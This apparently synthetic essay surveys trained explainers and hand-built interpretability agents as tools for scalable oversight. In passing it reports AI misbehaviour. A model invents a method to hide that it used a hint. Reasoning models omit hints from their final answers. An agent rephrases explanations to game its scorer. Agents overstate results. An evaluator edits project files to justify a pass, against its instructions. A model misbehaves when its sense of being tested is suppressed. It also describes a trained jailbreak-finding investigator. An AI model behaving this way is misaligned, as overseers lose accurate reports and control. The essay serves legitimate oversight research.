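# Trained explanation systems versus hand-built interpretability agents as a route to scalable oversight

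## What are the two approaches, and what does oversight need from them?

Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems in a way that stays reliable as they become more capable than the people supervising them. Part of that is finding out why a model produced a given output. Modern language models are too large for people to analyze by hand, so researchers now use other AI models to do it. One approach is a hand-built agent, an off-the-shelf language model given tools and a human-designed procedure for running experiments on the model under study. The other is a trained explainer, a model whose weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) are adjusted until its explanations score well on a measurable criterion.

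### Two questions an overseer might ask

In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, for the 9,950th prime number and the 49 primes after it. The model could not name them. They then put the right number into the prompt as a "top-secret shortcut", and the model answered correctly. When asked whether it had used a shortcut, the model tended to make up a clever method of computing primes.

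A hand-built agent would test this by running the prompt again without the hint, perhaps once more with a wrong number in it, and reporting whether the answer changed. A trained explainer doesn't need to rerun the prompt. Huang and colleagues gave theirs the internal numbers that Llama had computed while reading the prompt, along with a plain English question about shortcuts. One of its replies began, "Yes, it's using a top-secret shortcut."

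Explanations of refusals are harder to test. Huang and colleagues also gave Llama 50 harmful requests, and it refused them, typically citing the user's safety. Their explainer gave legal liability as the reason about half the time. An agent could look for internal signals that are active during a refusal, turn them down and see whether the refusal weakens. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) did roughly this with InterpAgent in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, and weakened one refusal while an unrelated one held. This shows that the signal contributes to refusing, but not whether the model refuses because of user safety or legal liability. Huang and colleagues concede that it is difficult to design an experiment that separates the two.

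The supporting evidence is thin. In 48 of the 50 cases, one of the most active internal concepts had a label that mentions legal contexts and responsibility, but the label also covers full stops and references to future events. The question put to the explainer, whether the assistant was more concerned about the user or itself, rather invites a self-interested answer. Nobody has a check for the motive behind a refusal that is as simple as deleting the hint and seeing what changes.

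### The basic terms

The subject model is the model that an overseer wants to explain. Some papers call it the "target model" or, as in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the "monitored model". The subject model's activations are the lists of numbers it computes between reading and producing words. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct produces a list of 4,096 numbers at each layer for each token (a word or piece of a word).

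Single numbers in these lists are hard to interpret. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) sets out the standard account, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network meant to separate these concepts. It rewrites each activation as a few active features from a large learned dictionary. *SAGE* (2025), a paper on feature-explaining agents, gives the example of a dictionary with 16,000 entries. The features have no labels, so a person or a model has to work out from the texts that activate a feature whether it represents legal clauses, French slang or nothing in particular.

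An explanation here is a statement in ordinary language about what is happening inside the subject model. It may be a label for one feature, a paragraph about one activation, or an answer to an overseer's question. A verifier is whatever scores the explanation. A second language model can read a feature label and predict which texts will activate the feature, and the score is how well its predictions match the measured activations. A second network can try to rebuild an activation from the paragraph about it alone. A judge model can also grade the text directly.

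A good score from a verifier is evidence that an explanation is true, though the strength of that evidence varies. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tested explainers trained by the rebuilding method on auditing tasks, including detecting whether a hint had misled a model. Results on all the tests improved early in training, but further training could make some of the auditing results worse.

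"Scalable oversight" has two common definitions. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) traces one to 2016, when the phrase meant making good use of limited human supervision during training. The other comes from Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) and concerns systems that may outperform people "on most skills relevant to the task at hand." Explaining a model's internals is one route to oversight, and others include having capable models debate each other in front of a weaker judge. *Comprehension Audits* says there is no documented case of a leading AI company using such oversight protocols in production. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that developers could use the same methods to push capabilities past what people can monitor.

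### Why asking the model is not enough

The easiest way to learn a model's reasons is to ask for them, or to read its chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested how far that reasoning can be trusted. Young gave 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions, added six kinds of hints, and looked at the cases where the hint changed the answer. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in between 39.7% of these cases (ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash) and 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). Earlier work that Young cites found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. These rates depend on how the reasoning is classified, and three methods applied to the same cases gave results spanning 12.9 percentage points.

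By a keyword count, Young found acknowledgment of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers, which are what the user sees. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reanalyzed the same data and found that reasoning and answer diverged in 55.4% of 10,506 cases where a hint had influenced the model. The figure was 92.5% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the model that acknowledged hints most often in its reasoning, so someone reading only its answers would have missed most of those acknowledgments.

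Self-explanations still have some value. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) assume that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on similar inputs. They showed a predictor model one case, such as a patient's profile and the subject model's verdict on heart disease, and had it predict the verdict on a patient who differed in at most two details. It did this once without the subject model's explanation and once with it. The score is the gain in accuracy divided by the largest possible gain. If accuracy rises from 70% without the explanation to 79% with it, the score is 9/30, or 30%.

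Across 18 models, the scores ranged from 11% to 37%. Explanations that other models wrote for the same answers helped less, even when those models were stronger, so the subject model's explanations seem to draw on information about itself that other models lack. But 5% to 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong guess. In one traffic dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let four men die rather than swerve into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the sexes were swapped, it chose to swerve into the men, and nothing in the first explanation alone would have warned an overseer of this.

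### From neuron labels to trained explainers

Automated explanation of language models began with one-shot labels. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI, in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 read texts that strongly activated a neuron and write a short description. OpenAI released descriptions for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2, of which just over 1,000 scored 0.8 or better. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) found high error rates and little causal effect even for the most confident descriptions. OpenAI said it hoped models would eventually form and test hypotheses as researchers do, and agents took up that idea. Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023), in *FIND*, let a language model choose its own test inputs for artificial functions whose rules were known. The best agent beat one-shot methods but still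 failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. MAIA, introduced by Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024) in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, added tools for generating and editing images to probe vision models. In 2022, some of the same researchers had trained a captioning model, MILAN, on human descriptions of features. Training became more prominent with LatentQA, a method for training a language model to take in another model's activations and answer questions about them. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained such models on more varied data. Predictive Concept Decoders first pass the activations through a short list of concepts. Natural language autoencoders, introduced by Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, learn to put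 an activation into words from which a second network can rebuild it.

### Three choices that the debate merges

The contrast between "trained" and "hand-built" combines three separate decisions: whether developers trained the explainer's weights for the task, whether a human designed the procedure it follows, and whether it receives activations or only text.

An explainer's training and its procedure can vary independently. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) compares a research agent, which investigates each component of a model for itself, with a one-shot set-up in which Claude Opus 4.1 interprets a fixed batch of experimental results in a single pass. Neither set-up involves training the explainer, so only the procedure differs. A trained system could also be an agent that runs experiments. Huang and colleagues, who favour training, propose an agent that learns to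 switch off the neurons behind a given behaviour and is rewarded according to the measured effect.

Systems can see activations more or less directly. In *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), an agent looking for the SAE feature that matches a concept submits up to 64 of its own texts at a time and gets back feature activations and rankings. The agent reads these measurements as text and never receives the underlying vectors. A trained explainer usually does receive them, which is one reason the choices tend to go together. Off-the-shelf models have some ability to describe raw activations, but when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started from an untrained copy of the subject model, it produced nonsense because it had never been given an activation in place of a word.

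| System | Trained to explain? | Procedure | What the explainer receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot neuron labels (2023) | No | Humans chose the steps; one pass | Texts that strongly activate a neuron |
| FIND agent (2023) | No | Human-designed loop; agent picks the inputs | A function's inputs and outputs |
| MAIA (2024) | No | Human-designed loop and tools | Images and measured neuron activations |
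| InterpAgent (2026) | No | Human-designed loop and tools | Texts and measured feature activations |
| Activation oracles (2025) | Yes | One question, one answer | Raw activations |
| Predictive Concept Decoders (2025) | Yes | One question, one answer | A few concepts computed from activations |
| Natural language autoencoders (2026) | Yes | One activation, one short text | A raw activation |
| Auditing agent with an autoencoder (2026) | Only the tool | Agent runs the investigation | The tool's explanations, among other evidence |

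The last row describes a mixture of the two approaches, which is common. In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an auditing agent uses a trained explainer as one of its tools. InterpAgent depends on SAEs, which are trained networks. Predictive Concept Decoders get the English labels for their concepts from a separate labelling pipeline.

### What oversight needs from an explanation

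An explanation has to be true, and the literature splits this into two properties that are easy to confuse. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) defines faithfulness as consistency with the model's actual decision process, and simulatability as how well people can predict the model's outputs from the explanation. An explanation could help people predict outputs in familiar cases while describing the wrong process. Anthropic reports a simpler failure, in which an autoencoder generated a false claim that a text contained the phrase "Wearing my white jacket". Anyone with the text can catch that error. A false claim about the model's reasoning can be just as fluent, but it is harder to catch because the overseer has no transcript of the reasoning to check it against.

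A human must also be able to use the explanation. The full list of 4,096 numbers is accurate, but an overseer can learn nothing from it. A label can also be accurate but unhelpful if it is too broad. In Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's study, a one-shot label described one feature as expressions of knowledge and understanding about technology and troubleshooting. Their agent wrote test texts, compared the activations, and found that the main trigger was informal French. The original label describes part of what the feature responds to, but it would be a poor guide for someone deciding what to do about the feature.

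Oversight also needs explanations in large numbers. InterpAgent tests each hypothesis on 24 texts, 12 that should activate the feature and 12 that should not, and may go through five rounds. At one hypothesis per round, a dictionary of 16,000 features would need up to 1.9 million test texts, plus the calls to the language model that writes and judges them. Trained explainers also require a lot of computation. Anthropic's autoencoders generate hundreds of tokens for every activation they read, so running them over every token of a long transcript is impractical.

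The volume of explanations must also keep pace with the strength of the subject models. OpenAI argued in 2023 that automated explanation would improve as the models doing the explaining improved. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's figures seem to fit this argument, but they are weak evidence that refining labels helps. A label refined by their loop beat the one-shot label for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. Each comparison set up to four refined labels against one original. If all five were equally good, a refined label would come first 80% of the time by chance, so 79% and 83% are about what chance would produce, and 64% is below it. Cases like the French feature are better evidence that testing helps, though they cannot show how often it does.

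## How do hand-built agents work, and where do they fall short?

A hand-built agent studies a model much as a human researcher would. It looks at examples, guesses at a rule, runs experiments that could prove the guess wrong, and writes up what it finds.

### One investigation, step by step

In a 2026 study, Parkhamchuk and Payne built an agent that labels SAE features in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. One of the features responds to text about recorded evidence.

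The agent starts by collecting the texts that activate the feature most strongly, a sample of those that activate it less, and some that don't activate it at all. The strongest examples often suggest a neat pattern, but weaker ones make up more than 98% of activations and look much messier. The agent can also check which next words the feature makes more likely.

The agent then forms a hypothesis. A reasonable first guess would be that this feature responds to the word "video". To test this, the agent writes texts that should activate the feature and texts that should not, and measures the feature's activation on each. Sentences about music videos make a good test because they contain the word but have nothing to do with evidence. From the results, the agent could tell that the feature responds to recorded evidence and not to videos in general. The agent can also write pairs of sentences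 that differ only in the suspected trigger, or look for unusual cases that would contradict its explanation.

These experiments change only the text. The agent can also change the model's activations, which is called steering. Each SAE feature has a direction, which is a list of numbers as long as the activation. Steering adds a multiple of that direction to the activation while the model is writing, so an activation h becomes h + αd, where d is the direction and α is the strength. Steering with a feature that helps to produce certain words should make those words more common, while a feature that only accompanies a topic should have little effect on the output. The model writes gibberish when the strength is too high, so the tool searches for a suitable value.

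Finally, the agent scores its explanation, revises it if necessary and reports it in a sentence or two. Parkhamchuk and Payne also had to give the agent a way to take notes, because it tended to lose track of its early findings in long investigations.

### Where the design came from

The design dates from 2023, when Schwettmann and colleagues built FIND, a set of more than 2,000 functions with known rules. Some do arithmetic, some rearrange letters, and some imitate a neuron by returning a number close to 1 for any word related to a hidden concept. In one example, an agent running on GPT-4 tested a function whose hidden concept was road transport. It first tried cat, dog, fish, tree, car and house, and car scored 0.98 while the others scored almost nothing. In later batches, bicycle scored 0.41, bus 0.98, motorcycle 0.95 and scooter 0.54, while airplane, boat and helicopter scored close to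 zero. The agent concluded that the function picks out ground transportation vehicles. This is nearly right, but it wrongly includes trains, even though the agent had already tried "train" and got 0.13.

The agent's main difficulty was finding useful inputs to start from. A second model tested its descriptions of hidden concepts by using each one to pick the matching word out of three, so guessing would score about 0.33. GPT-4 scored 0.56 when it had to choose every test word itself and 0.89 when it began with a prepared list that included two words related to the concept. But it also scored 0.89 when it saw the results for such a list and ran no experiments. Experiments were more useful for functions that encode facts, such as the capitals of countries, where the agent might have to discover that the rule doesn't hold for countries in Asia. On these functions, GPT-4 scored 0.74 from the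 prepared list alone and 0.92 when it could also experiment.

*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (2024) describes MAIA, an agent that applied the same loop to real vision models. MAIA ran on GPT-4V and wrote short Python programs that called a handful of tools. One tool retrieved the 15 photographs that most activated a neuron. Others generated or edited images, so that MAIA could put antelope horns on a horse and check whether the neuron's response changed. To limit bias, MAIA could also prompt a fresh copy of GPT-4V, without sharing its hypotheses, to describe what the images had in common.

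MAIA's developers tested it on 85 artificial neurons with known triggers. Human judges saw a neuron's true trigger and two descriptions, and chose the better match. They preferred MAIA's description to that of MILAN, the earlier captioning model, 73% of the time, and to a human expert's 53% of the time. On real neurons, the experts did better than MAIA. In one test, people read a description and tried to pick which of four sets of images activates the neuron. For the image classifier ResNet-152, they were right 66% of the time with MILAN's descriptions, 79% with MAIA's and 85% with the experts'. It is unclear how much MAIA's experiments added, because CLIP-Dissect, an older method that runs none, predicted what activates a neuron about as well as MAIA in two of the three vision models, though much worse in the third.

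A more practical test used a classifier for four breeds of dog. In its training pictures, each breed usually appeared against one kind of background, so the classifier had partly learned to recognize backgrounds. MAIA examined 50 of the classifier's most informative neurons and kept 22 that seemed to respond to the dog alone. Using only those neurons raised the classifier's accuracy on pictures with different backgrounds from 73.1% to 83.7%. Choosing neurons by their MILAN descriptions gave 78.6%.

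Like human researchers, MAIA also sometimes stopped testing too soon, after an image it had generated activated a neuron more strongly than any photograph had. In one case it generated an underwater scene, measured a high activation and wrote a description that fitted little besides that scene. Its developers concluded that it still needed human supervision.

### What the design does well

The parts of a hand-built agent are easy to replace. MAIA's labels became more accurate when its developers changed the image generator from Stable Diffusion to DALL-E 3. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) kept most of MAIA's interface but moved to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and let the agent write its code more freely. *AnyBottle* (2026) still uses a MAIA agent to label visual concepts, with a shorter prompt for models that run locally and a limit of 25 rounds.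 None of these changes required retraining the agent.

The agents also get better as general models improve. In the early studies, weaker models were barely usable. Llama 2 often made up a function's output without running the function, and Gemini 1.0 Pro reported an activation of 14.21 for a cat picture it had never generated. By September 2026, *SAEScientist-Bench* could test ten agents running on models such as Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3. Each had to find the SAE feature that best matches a concept, in a dictionary of 131,072 features. The best agent scored 92.9 out of 100 for choosing features that respond to the concept and not to similar texts, while features chosen by experts scored 98.9. Agents also tended to rank higher when their underlying models ranked higher on a general index of ability, with a rank correlation of 0.80, where 1 would mean the same order.

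The same agents were much worse at finding features that change what the model writes. A judge model rated how strongly the steered text expressed the concept, from 0 to 4. Features from the best agent on this measure raised the rating by about 1.3 points more than the controls did, and the experts' features raised it by 2.3 points more. This comparison puts the agents at a disadvantage, because they could measure which texts activated a feature but could not try steering with it before submitting their answer, and some of the experts' features came from a public collection of steering presets. But better tools would not solve everything, because the agents also often misread the measurements they had.

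Another advantage of these agents is that they leave a record. The InterpAgent system of Marin-Llobet and Ferrando logs its prompts, measurements and interventions, so a reader who doubts a label can find the tests behind it and rerun them. Some of the logged experiments are interventions, such as the one that weakened a refusal, and they give evidence about cause and effect that reading more examples could not. *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, a research agenda, also favors explicit hypothesis testing over systems that learn to translate activations into language. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* applies the approach to whole models, although one of its agents produces many worrying transcripts that a human must review.

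### How an agent can overfit without training

Parkhamchuk and Payne built their agent to improve on Delphi, a widely used tool from the research group EleutherAI for generating one-shot labels. They checked its explanations of 50 features by hand and judged that 19 failed. Seven were too broad or too narrow. Another seven described the texts that activate a feature, even though the feature is better understood by its effect on the next word. Three were unclear or too long, including one that used 89 words where 14 would have been enough. The remaining two were wrong.

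The agent had tools for each of these problems and cost $0.39 to $1.70 per feature. Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent* recommends a more open-ended set-up, in which agents run experiments in a general-purpose coding notebook. Parkhamchuk and Payne considered this but expected it to be slower, more expensive, and harder to debug.

They then compared the agent with Delphi and with human interpretability researchers, who could test their own prompts and steer the model. All three explained the same 27 features. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, wrote the automated explanations and did the scoring. In the detection test, the scorer reads an explanation and predicts which sentences activate the feature. In the fuzzing test, it predicts whether highlighted words activate the feature. A third score uses embeddings, which are numerical summaries of a text's meaning.

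| Explanations by | Average | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Features where it scored best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 83.8% | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 13 |
| Agent | 81.6% | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 13 |
| Human experts | 67.6% | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 1 |

The comparison covers only 27 features from one layer of one small model, so the small gap between the agent and Delphi is weak evidence that either is better. The experts' low scores are more surprising. For example, one feature responds to phrases such as "so far". The human explanation, which specified "so" or "thus" in "so far" or "thus far", and "to" in "to date", scored 59% on detection. Delphi's explanation was the phrase "so far", and it scored 97.5%.

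Parkhamchuk and Payne think the scorer has trouble applying careful explanations. It has to turn each explanation into a rule for sorting sentences, and a short rule is easier to apply than one with qualifications. The embedding scores fit this account, since the experts' explanations scored nearly the same as the others on that measure. This doesn't show that the experts were right about every feature. They wrote their explanations to meet criteria that Parkhamchuk and Payne had chosen, and the claim that these explanations are better rests on the same criteria.

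The agent could check its score during an investigation, which affected how it worked. In one run it tested four theories over five rounds, then rephrased its explanation 45 times for a 2% gain in score, without running another experiment. In several other runs it found a correct explanation and then revised it into a worse one. As the developers rewrote the agent's instructions, its explanations also came to resemble Delphi's, because explanations of that kind scored well.

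This also explains why the agent rarely used its steering tool. About 15% of the features were best explained by their effect on the output, and steering is a good way to discover such effects. But knowing how a feature affects the next word does little to help predict which sentences activate it. The human expert wrote that one feature anticipates a word related to applications, and this explanation scored 55% on detection. Delphi's explanation described the input instead and scored 85.5%, even though Parkhamchuk and Payne consider it wrong. An agent that had used steering to reach the expert's answer would probably have scored lower.

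A system can therefore overfit to the verifier without any training, meaning that its explanations score better without becoming more accurate or more useful. This can happen whenever a system produces many candidate explanations and keeps the highest-scoring one. Parkhamchuk and Payne also wrote a simple script that tried several styles of explanation for each feature and kept the best-scoring one, and it beat both Delphi and the agent. InterpAgent runs a similar risk because it ranks its explanations on the same seven measures that guide its revisions. Its steering test is optional and by default doesn't count toward the ranking.

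Parkhamchuk and Payne suggest that the agent may also have failed to beat Delphi because the scores have a ceiling. Many SAE features have no meaning that fits into a sentence. The best explanations averaged 91.6% for features where a single token accounted for at least half of the activation, but 76.7% where no token accounted for even a tenth. They call this weak evidence that the features, rather than the method, limit the scores. However, the script's success suggests that Delphi and the agent had not quite reached any such ceiling.

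### Testing agents against published findings

One alternative to an automatic score is to check whether an agent can reproduce human researchers' findings. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* tried this in March 2026 with six published studies of circuits, groups of components that together perform a task. In one task, a model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and has to supply "Mary". Researchers had identified the attention heads (components that move information between words) involved. Some copy the right name to the end of the sentence, and others suppress the name that appears twice.

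The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.1, was given the components of each circuit and had to work out what each one did. It could inspect which words a head attended to, or replace a component's output with its output on a different sentence and check what changed. In each round it wrote three to five hypotheses and chose the next experiments. It made about 14 tool calls per component. GPT-5 then matched the agent's descriptions to the published ones.

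The agent's final descriptions matched the published ones fairly well, but the one-shot version, in which Claude could not run experiments of its own, matched them about as often. This kind of scoring gives no credit for good research along the way. For example, the agent tested whether one head depended on the sentence being about people by trying a sentence about a company and its client.

Some of the agreement may also have come from memory. When the researchers asked Claude about the Mary and John circuit without giving it any data, it listed the exact heads and their roles. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of having memorized the circuit. For another task, Claude could guess something close to the published mechanism. These problems were easy to miss because Claude never mentioned recognizing the task during the analysis and still got some answers wrong.

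The researchers mixed the real experimental results with shuffled ones to measure how much Claude relied on memory. Accuracy hardly changed until the shuffled results made up about 70% of the mixture, and then it fell sharply, so Claude was using the evidence at least in part. Its resistance to smaller amounts of noise could reflect either memory or an ability to see the pattern through the noise. The difference matters a great deal for oversight, because nobody will have published the answers for a new model.

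The published answers can be wrong too. One study described an attention head as attending to the previous token, but on 150 ordinary texts the head attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. An agent that noticed this would lose marks for disagreeing with the experts.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* therefore proposes a test that needs no published answers. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's predictions. The researchers swapped the weights that determine which tokens each head attends to, then separately those that determine what information it passes on, and averaged the two changes in predictions to get a distance between the heads. They used these distances to check whether an agent had grouped similar heads together. Each head's score is (b − a) / max(a, b), where a is its average distance from the other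 heads in its group and b is its average distance from those in the nearest other group. Scores range from −1 to 1, and higher is better.

In the Mary and John task on GPT-2 Small, random groups averaged −0.28 and the experts' groups scored 0.21. The agent averaged 0.03 and the one-shot version −0.08. Both systems beat random grouping on all five tasks tested, but neither was consistently better than the other. The test is harder to pass from memory or by guessing, though a model that has memorized the published groups could still do well on a famous circuit. It also checks only the groups, so an agent could group the heads correctly and still describe their job incorrectly.

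### Checking the research itself

Tan (2025), in *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, argued that knowing whether to trust experimental results is now a harder problem than running the experiments, which coding agents can already do on request. For example, an agent may claim to have switched off a component and measured the effect when its code does neither.

Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built a second agent, MechEvalAgent, to catch such errors. It checks whether a project's conclusions follow from its results, whether the code runs and reproduces those results, and whether the findings hold for new data or another model. They tried it on 30 interpretability projects, 20 by AI agents and 10 by humans. Over 90% of the projects, including some by humans, had at least one reproducibility problem.

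Some of the errors were serious. One agent was meant to isolate the circuit behind the Mary and John task. Its circuit retained −4.2% of the model's performance, meaning that the circuit alone slightly favored the wrong name, yet the agent concluded that the evidence "strongly supports" its hypothesis. Another agent reported a correlation of 0.66 without mentioning that it had used only the first 20 examples. The correlation on the full dataset was 0.72, so the error made the result look worse, but a reader of the report would not have known that most of the data was missing.

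MechEvalAgent agreed with human reviewers more than 80% of the time. It found 67 of the 87 failures they had found, and 51 they had not. When it could not run the code, agreement fell to about 45%, so a well-written report is a poor guide to the quality of the work. The 51 extra failures call for some caution because MechEvalAgent reviewed each project three times and counted any failure that appeared in at least one review, whereas a single person reviewed each project once. The human reviewers rated its judgments above 4.7 out of 5 on average, but they also co-wrote the study.

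In early runs, the evaluator sometimes edited a project's source files to justify a pass, although its instructions forbade this. Bai and colleagues nearly eliminated the problem by using stricter prompts and limiting which files the evaluator could change.

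## Why might a trained assistant do better?

The main case for training comes from Jacob Steinhardt, a co-founder of Transluce, the non-profit lab that built Predictive Concept Decoders. He argues that hand-built agents can only be as good as the general-purpose model inside them, which was not trained to study other models.

### The argument

Steinhardt's argument has five steps:

1. Many questions about an AI system are hard to answer, but a proposed answer is easy to check.
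2. When a computer can do the checking, the check produces a score, and developers can train a model to earn higher scores.
3. AI systems generate huge amounts of data for this kind of training.
4. How well a model does a task depends mostly on how much data and computation went into learning it.
5. A model trained specifically for oversight can therefore become better at it than any human before general-purpose models do.

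One of Steinhardt's examples for the first step is a coding assistant that sometimes slips malware into a user's code. Finding a situation where it does this might take a long search, but checking a suspected case is much easier. Similarly, a researcher can test a claim that X causes Y by changing X and seeing whether Y changes too. There is also plenty of data, since Llama-3.1-70B has 2.3 million neurons, and each produces an activation for every token the model reads.

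Researchers call the fourth step the "bitter lesson", and Steinhardt cites recent gains in math and coding, where answers are also easy to check. Results from Huang and colleagues' explainer support it only in part. More training text improved the explainer, but some measures of quality leveled off at around 100 million tokens, which is very little by the standards of language models.

Steinhardt also argues that off-the-shelf models will be superhuman at oversight only when they are superhuman in general, and by then the models that need overseeing will be superhuman too. A specialized assistant could arrive earlier. It could also be small, so non-profits and universities might be able to oversee the largest developers' systems without first building a frontier model. These groups would not have the conflict of interest that developers have when they judge their own products.

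The first step is true of some questions but not others. A prompt that makes a model write malware proves that the model can do it, but no single example can prove that it never will, which is often what an overseer wants to know before a release. Other questions, such as why a model refused a request, have no simple check.

### Describing neurons

An early test of the idea used neuron labels. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) started with GPT-4o mini, a small general-purpose model. They gave it texts that strongly activate a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and had it generate 50 candidate descriptions of what the neuron responds to. A second model, the simulator, used each description to predict the neuron's activations on other texts, and the description's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations. For one neuron, the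 description "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation" scored 0.01, while a list of word fragments including "stab", "LAB" and "CAB" scored 0.86.

Choi and colleagues kept the best candidate description for each of 2,000 neurons and fine-tuned GPT-4o mini to produce such descriptions directly. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the fine-tuned model's best descriptions of 8,000 neurons, and the resulting explainer scored slightly higher than the fine-tuned GPT-4o mini. Labeling all 458,752 neurons with the fine-tuned GPT-4o mini cost about $21,000, or 4.6 cents per neuron. Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent cost at least eight times as much per feature.

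The fine-tuned GPT-4o mini was also compared with a human expert on 100 neurons. The expert, who was one of the researchers, could see the simulator's scores and revise descriptions in response. On held-out texts, the model's descriptions scored 0.61 on average and the expert's 0.55. But the model had 25 attempts per neuron while the expert had about three, and the simulator had been trained on descriptions much like the model's. With an off-the-shelf Llama-3.1-70B as the simulator, the model averaged 0.38 and the expert 0.34.

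Steinhardt calls this work direct evidence that oversight ability can be separated from general ability, because an explainer with 8 billion parameters outperformed GPT-4, which is probably about ten times larger. But the published comparison was with GPT-4o mini, a much cheaper model than GPT-4. The small explainer had also learned from descriptions written by a version of GPT-4o mini, so its skill came partly from a general-purpose model. The original GPT-4o mini needed 150 guesses to match 50 from a fine-tuned version, so training it helped only about as much as sampling more would have. The study shows that a small model can label neurons well and cheaply, but it is weaker evidence that training can take a model past human experts, especially since Steinhardt thinks the explainer is probably exploiting the simulator to some extent. Steinhardt also reports that the higher-scoring descriptions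 did look better in spot checks.

### Searching for bad behavior

The first step of the argument fits best when the task is finding prompts that make a model misbehave. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) trained a copy of Llama-3.1-8B, the investigator, to find such prompts for the original model. They collected ordinary prompts and the original model's responses, then trained the investigator to take a response and generate a prompt that might have produced it. The investigator then proposed several prompts for each target response, and they trained it further to prefer the ones that made the response more likely.

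In some runs the investigator mostly learned to write "repeat after me" followed by the target. This works, but it reveals little about the subject model. Li and colleagues therefore added more rounds of training, each of which penalized the kinds of prompts that earlier rounds had found. Their overall objective is

E[log p_m(y | x)] + β₁H(p_θ) − β₂H(p_θ, p_m)

where x is the prompt, y is the target response, p_m is the subject model and p_θ is the investigator. The first term rises as the prompt makes the target more likely. The second rewards variety, and the third penalizes prompts that don't read like natural text. The two β values set how much variety and fluency count.

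When the target was a kind of behavior rather than an exact string, a judge model scored the response. Li and colleagues took 3,600 targets from a collection of common misconceptions, such as the belief that the color red angers bulls. The investigator got the subject model to support 85% of them within 25 attempts. It also succeeded on 81% of 3,804 descriptions of disordered behavior from a psychiatric manual. After the first stage of training, these success rates were already 82% and 76%. The later stages made more difference for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to comply with requests it should refuse. They raised the success rate on 50 harmful requests from 42% to 98%.

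Checking was sometimes harder than the argument assumes. One target was the claim that a vampire's bite turns people into vampires. The investigator's prompt was a first-person horror story, and the subject model's reply kept to the story's premise. Li and colleagues present this as a hallucination, although many readers would call it fiction.

For misconceptions and disordered behavior, the study compared the finished investigator with earlier stages of its own training, not with an off-the-shelf agent. For jailbreaks, an existing method that doesn't train an investigator had already achieved a reported 100% on the same kind of test, though with longer prompts. The study shows that an automatic check can be used to train a useful search assistant, but leaves open whether a hand-built one would do as well.

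*Surfacing Pathological Behaviors in Language Models* (2025), by Chowdhury and colleagues, searched for behaviors too rare to show up in ordinary testing. According to Transluce's profile on 3Blue1Brown's careers page, *3b1b Talent*, agents trained by reinforcement learning (learning from rewards) write realistic prompts for open-weight models, and a statistical lower bound estimates how often and how strongly the responses show a given behavior. Steinhardt reports that the two projects searched more than 40 million tokens of input and found responses that encouraged self-harm, expressed anger at the user or reinforced delusions.

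### Between two views of interpretability

Steinhardt places the proposal between two views of interpretability. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that researchers should measure progress on concrete tasks, such as discovering a goal hidden in a model, and should try the simplest methods first. They were disappointed by progress on reverse-engineering whole networks, and they think partial understanding can be enough. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misalignment in Anthropic's tests, but it misbehaved about 8% of the time after researchers suppressed its internal signal that it was being tested. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao of OpenAI defends the aim of fully understanding how networks work. Gao points to progress in finding simpler and more faithful circuits, and argues that knowing the mechanism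 makes it much easier to work out what is really going on.

Steinhardt combines Nanda's measurable tasks with Gao's goal of complete understanding, but the assistant would have that understanding, and people would ask it questions. Nanda's advice to start simple, however, suggests prompting a general model before training a new one. His team also warns against tuning a method too closely to one task, since a lie detector that only catches explicit admissions could score perfectly on a test and still miss strategic deception. Someone with Gao's aims might object that the assistant is itself a neural network that nobody understands.

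### Are off-the-shelf models still holding agents back?

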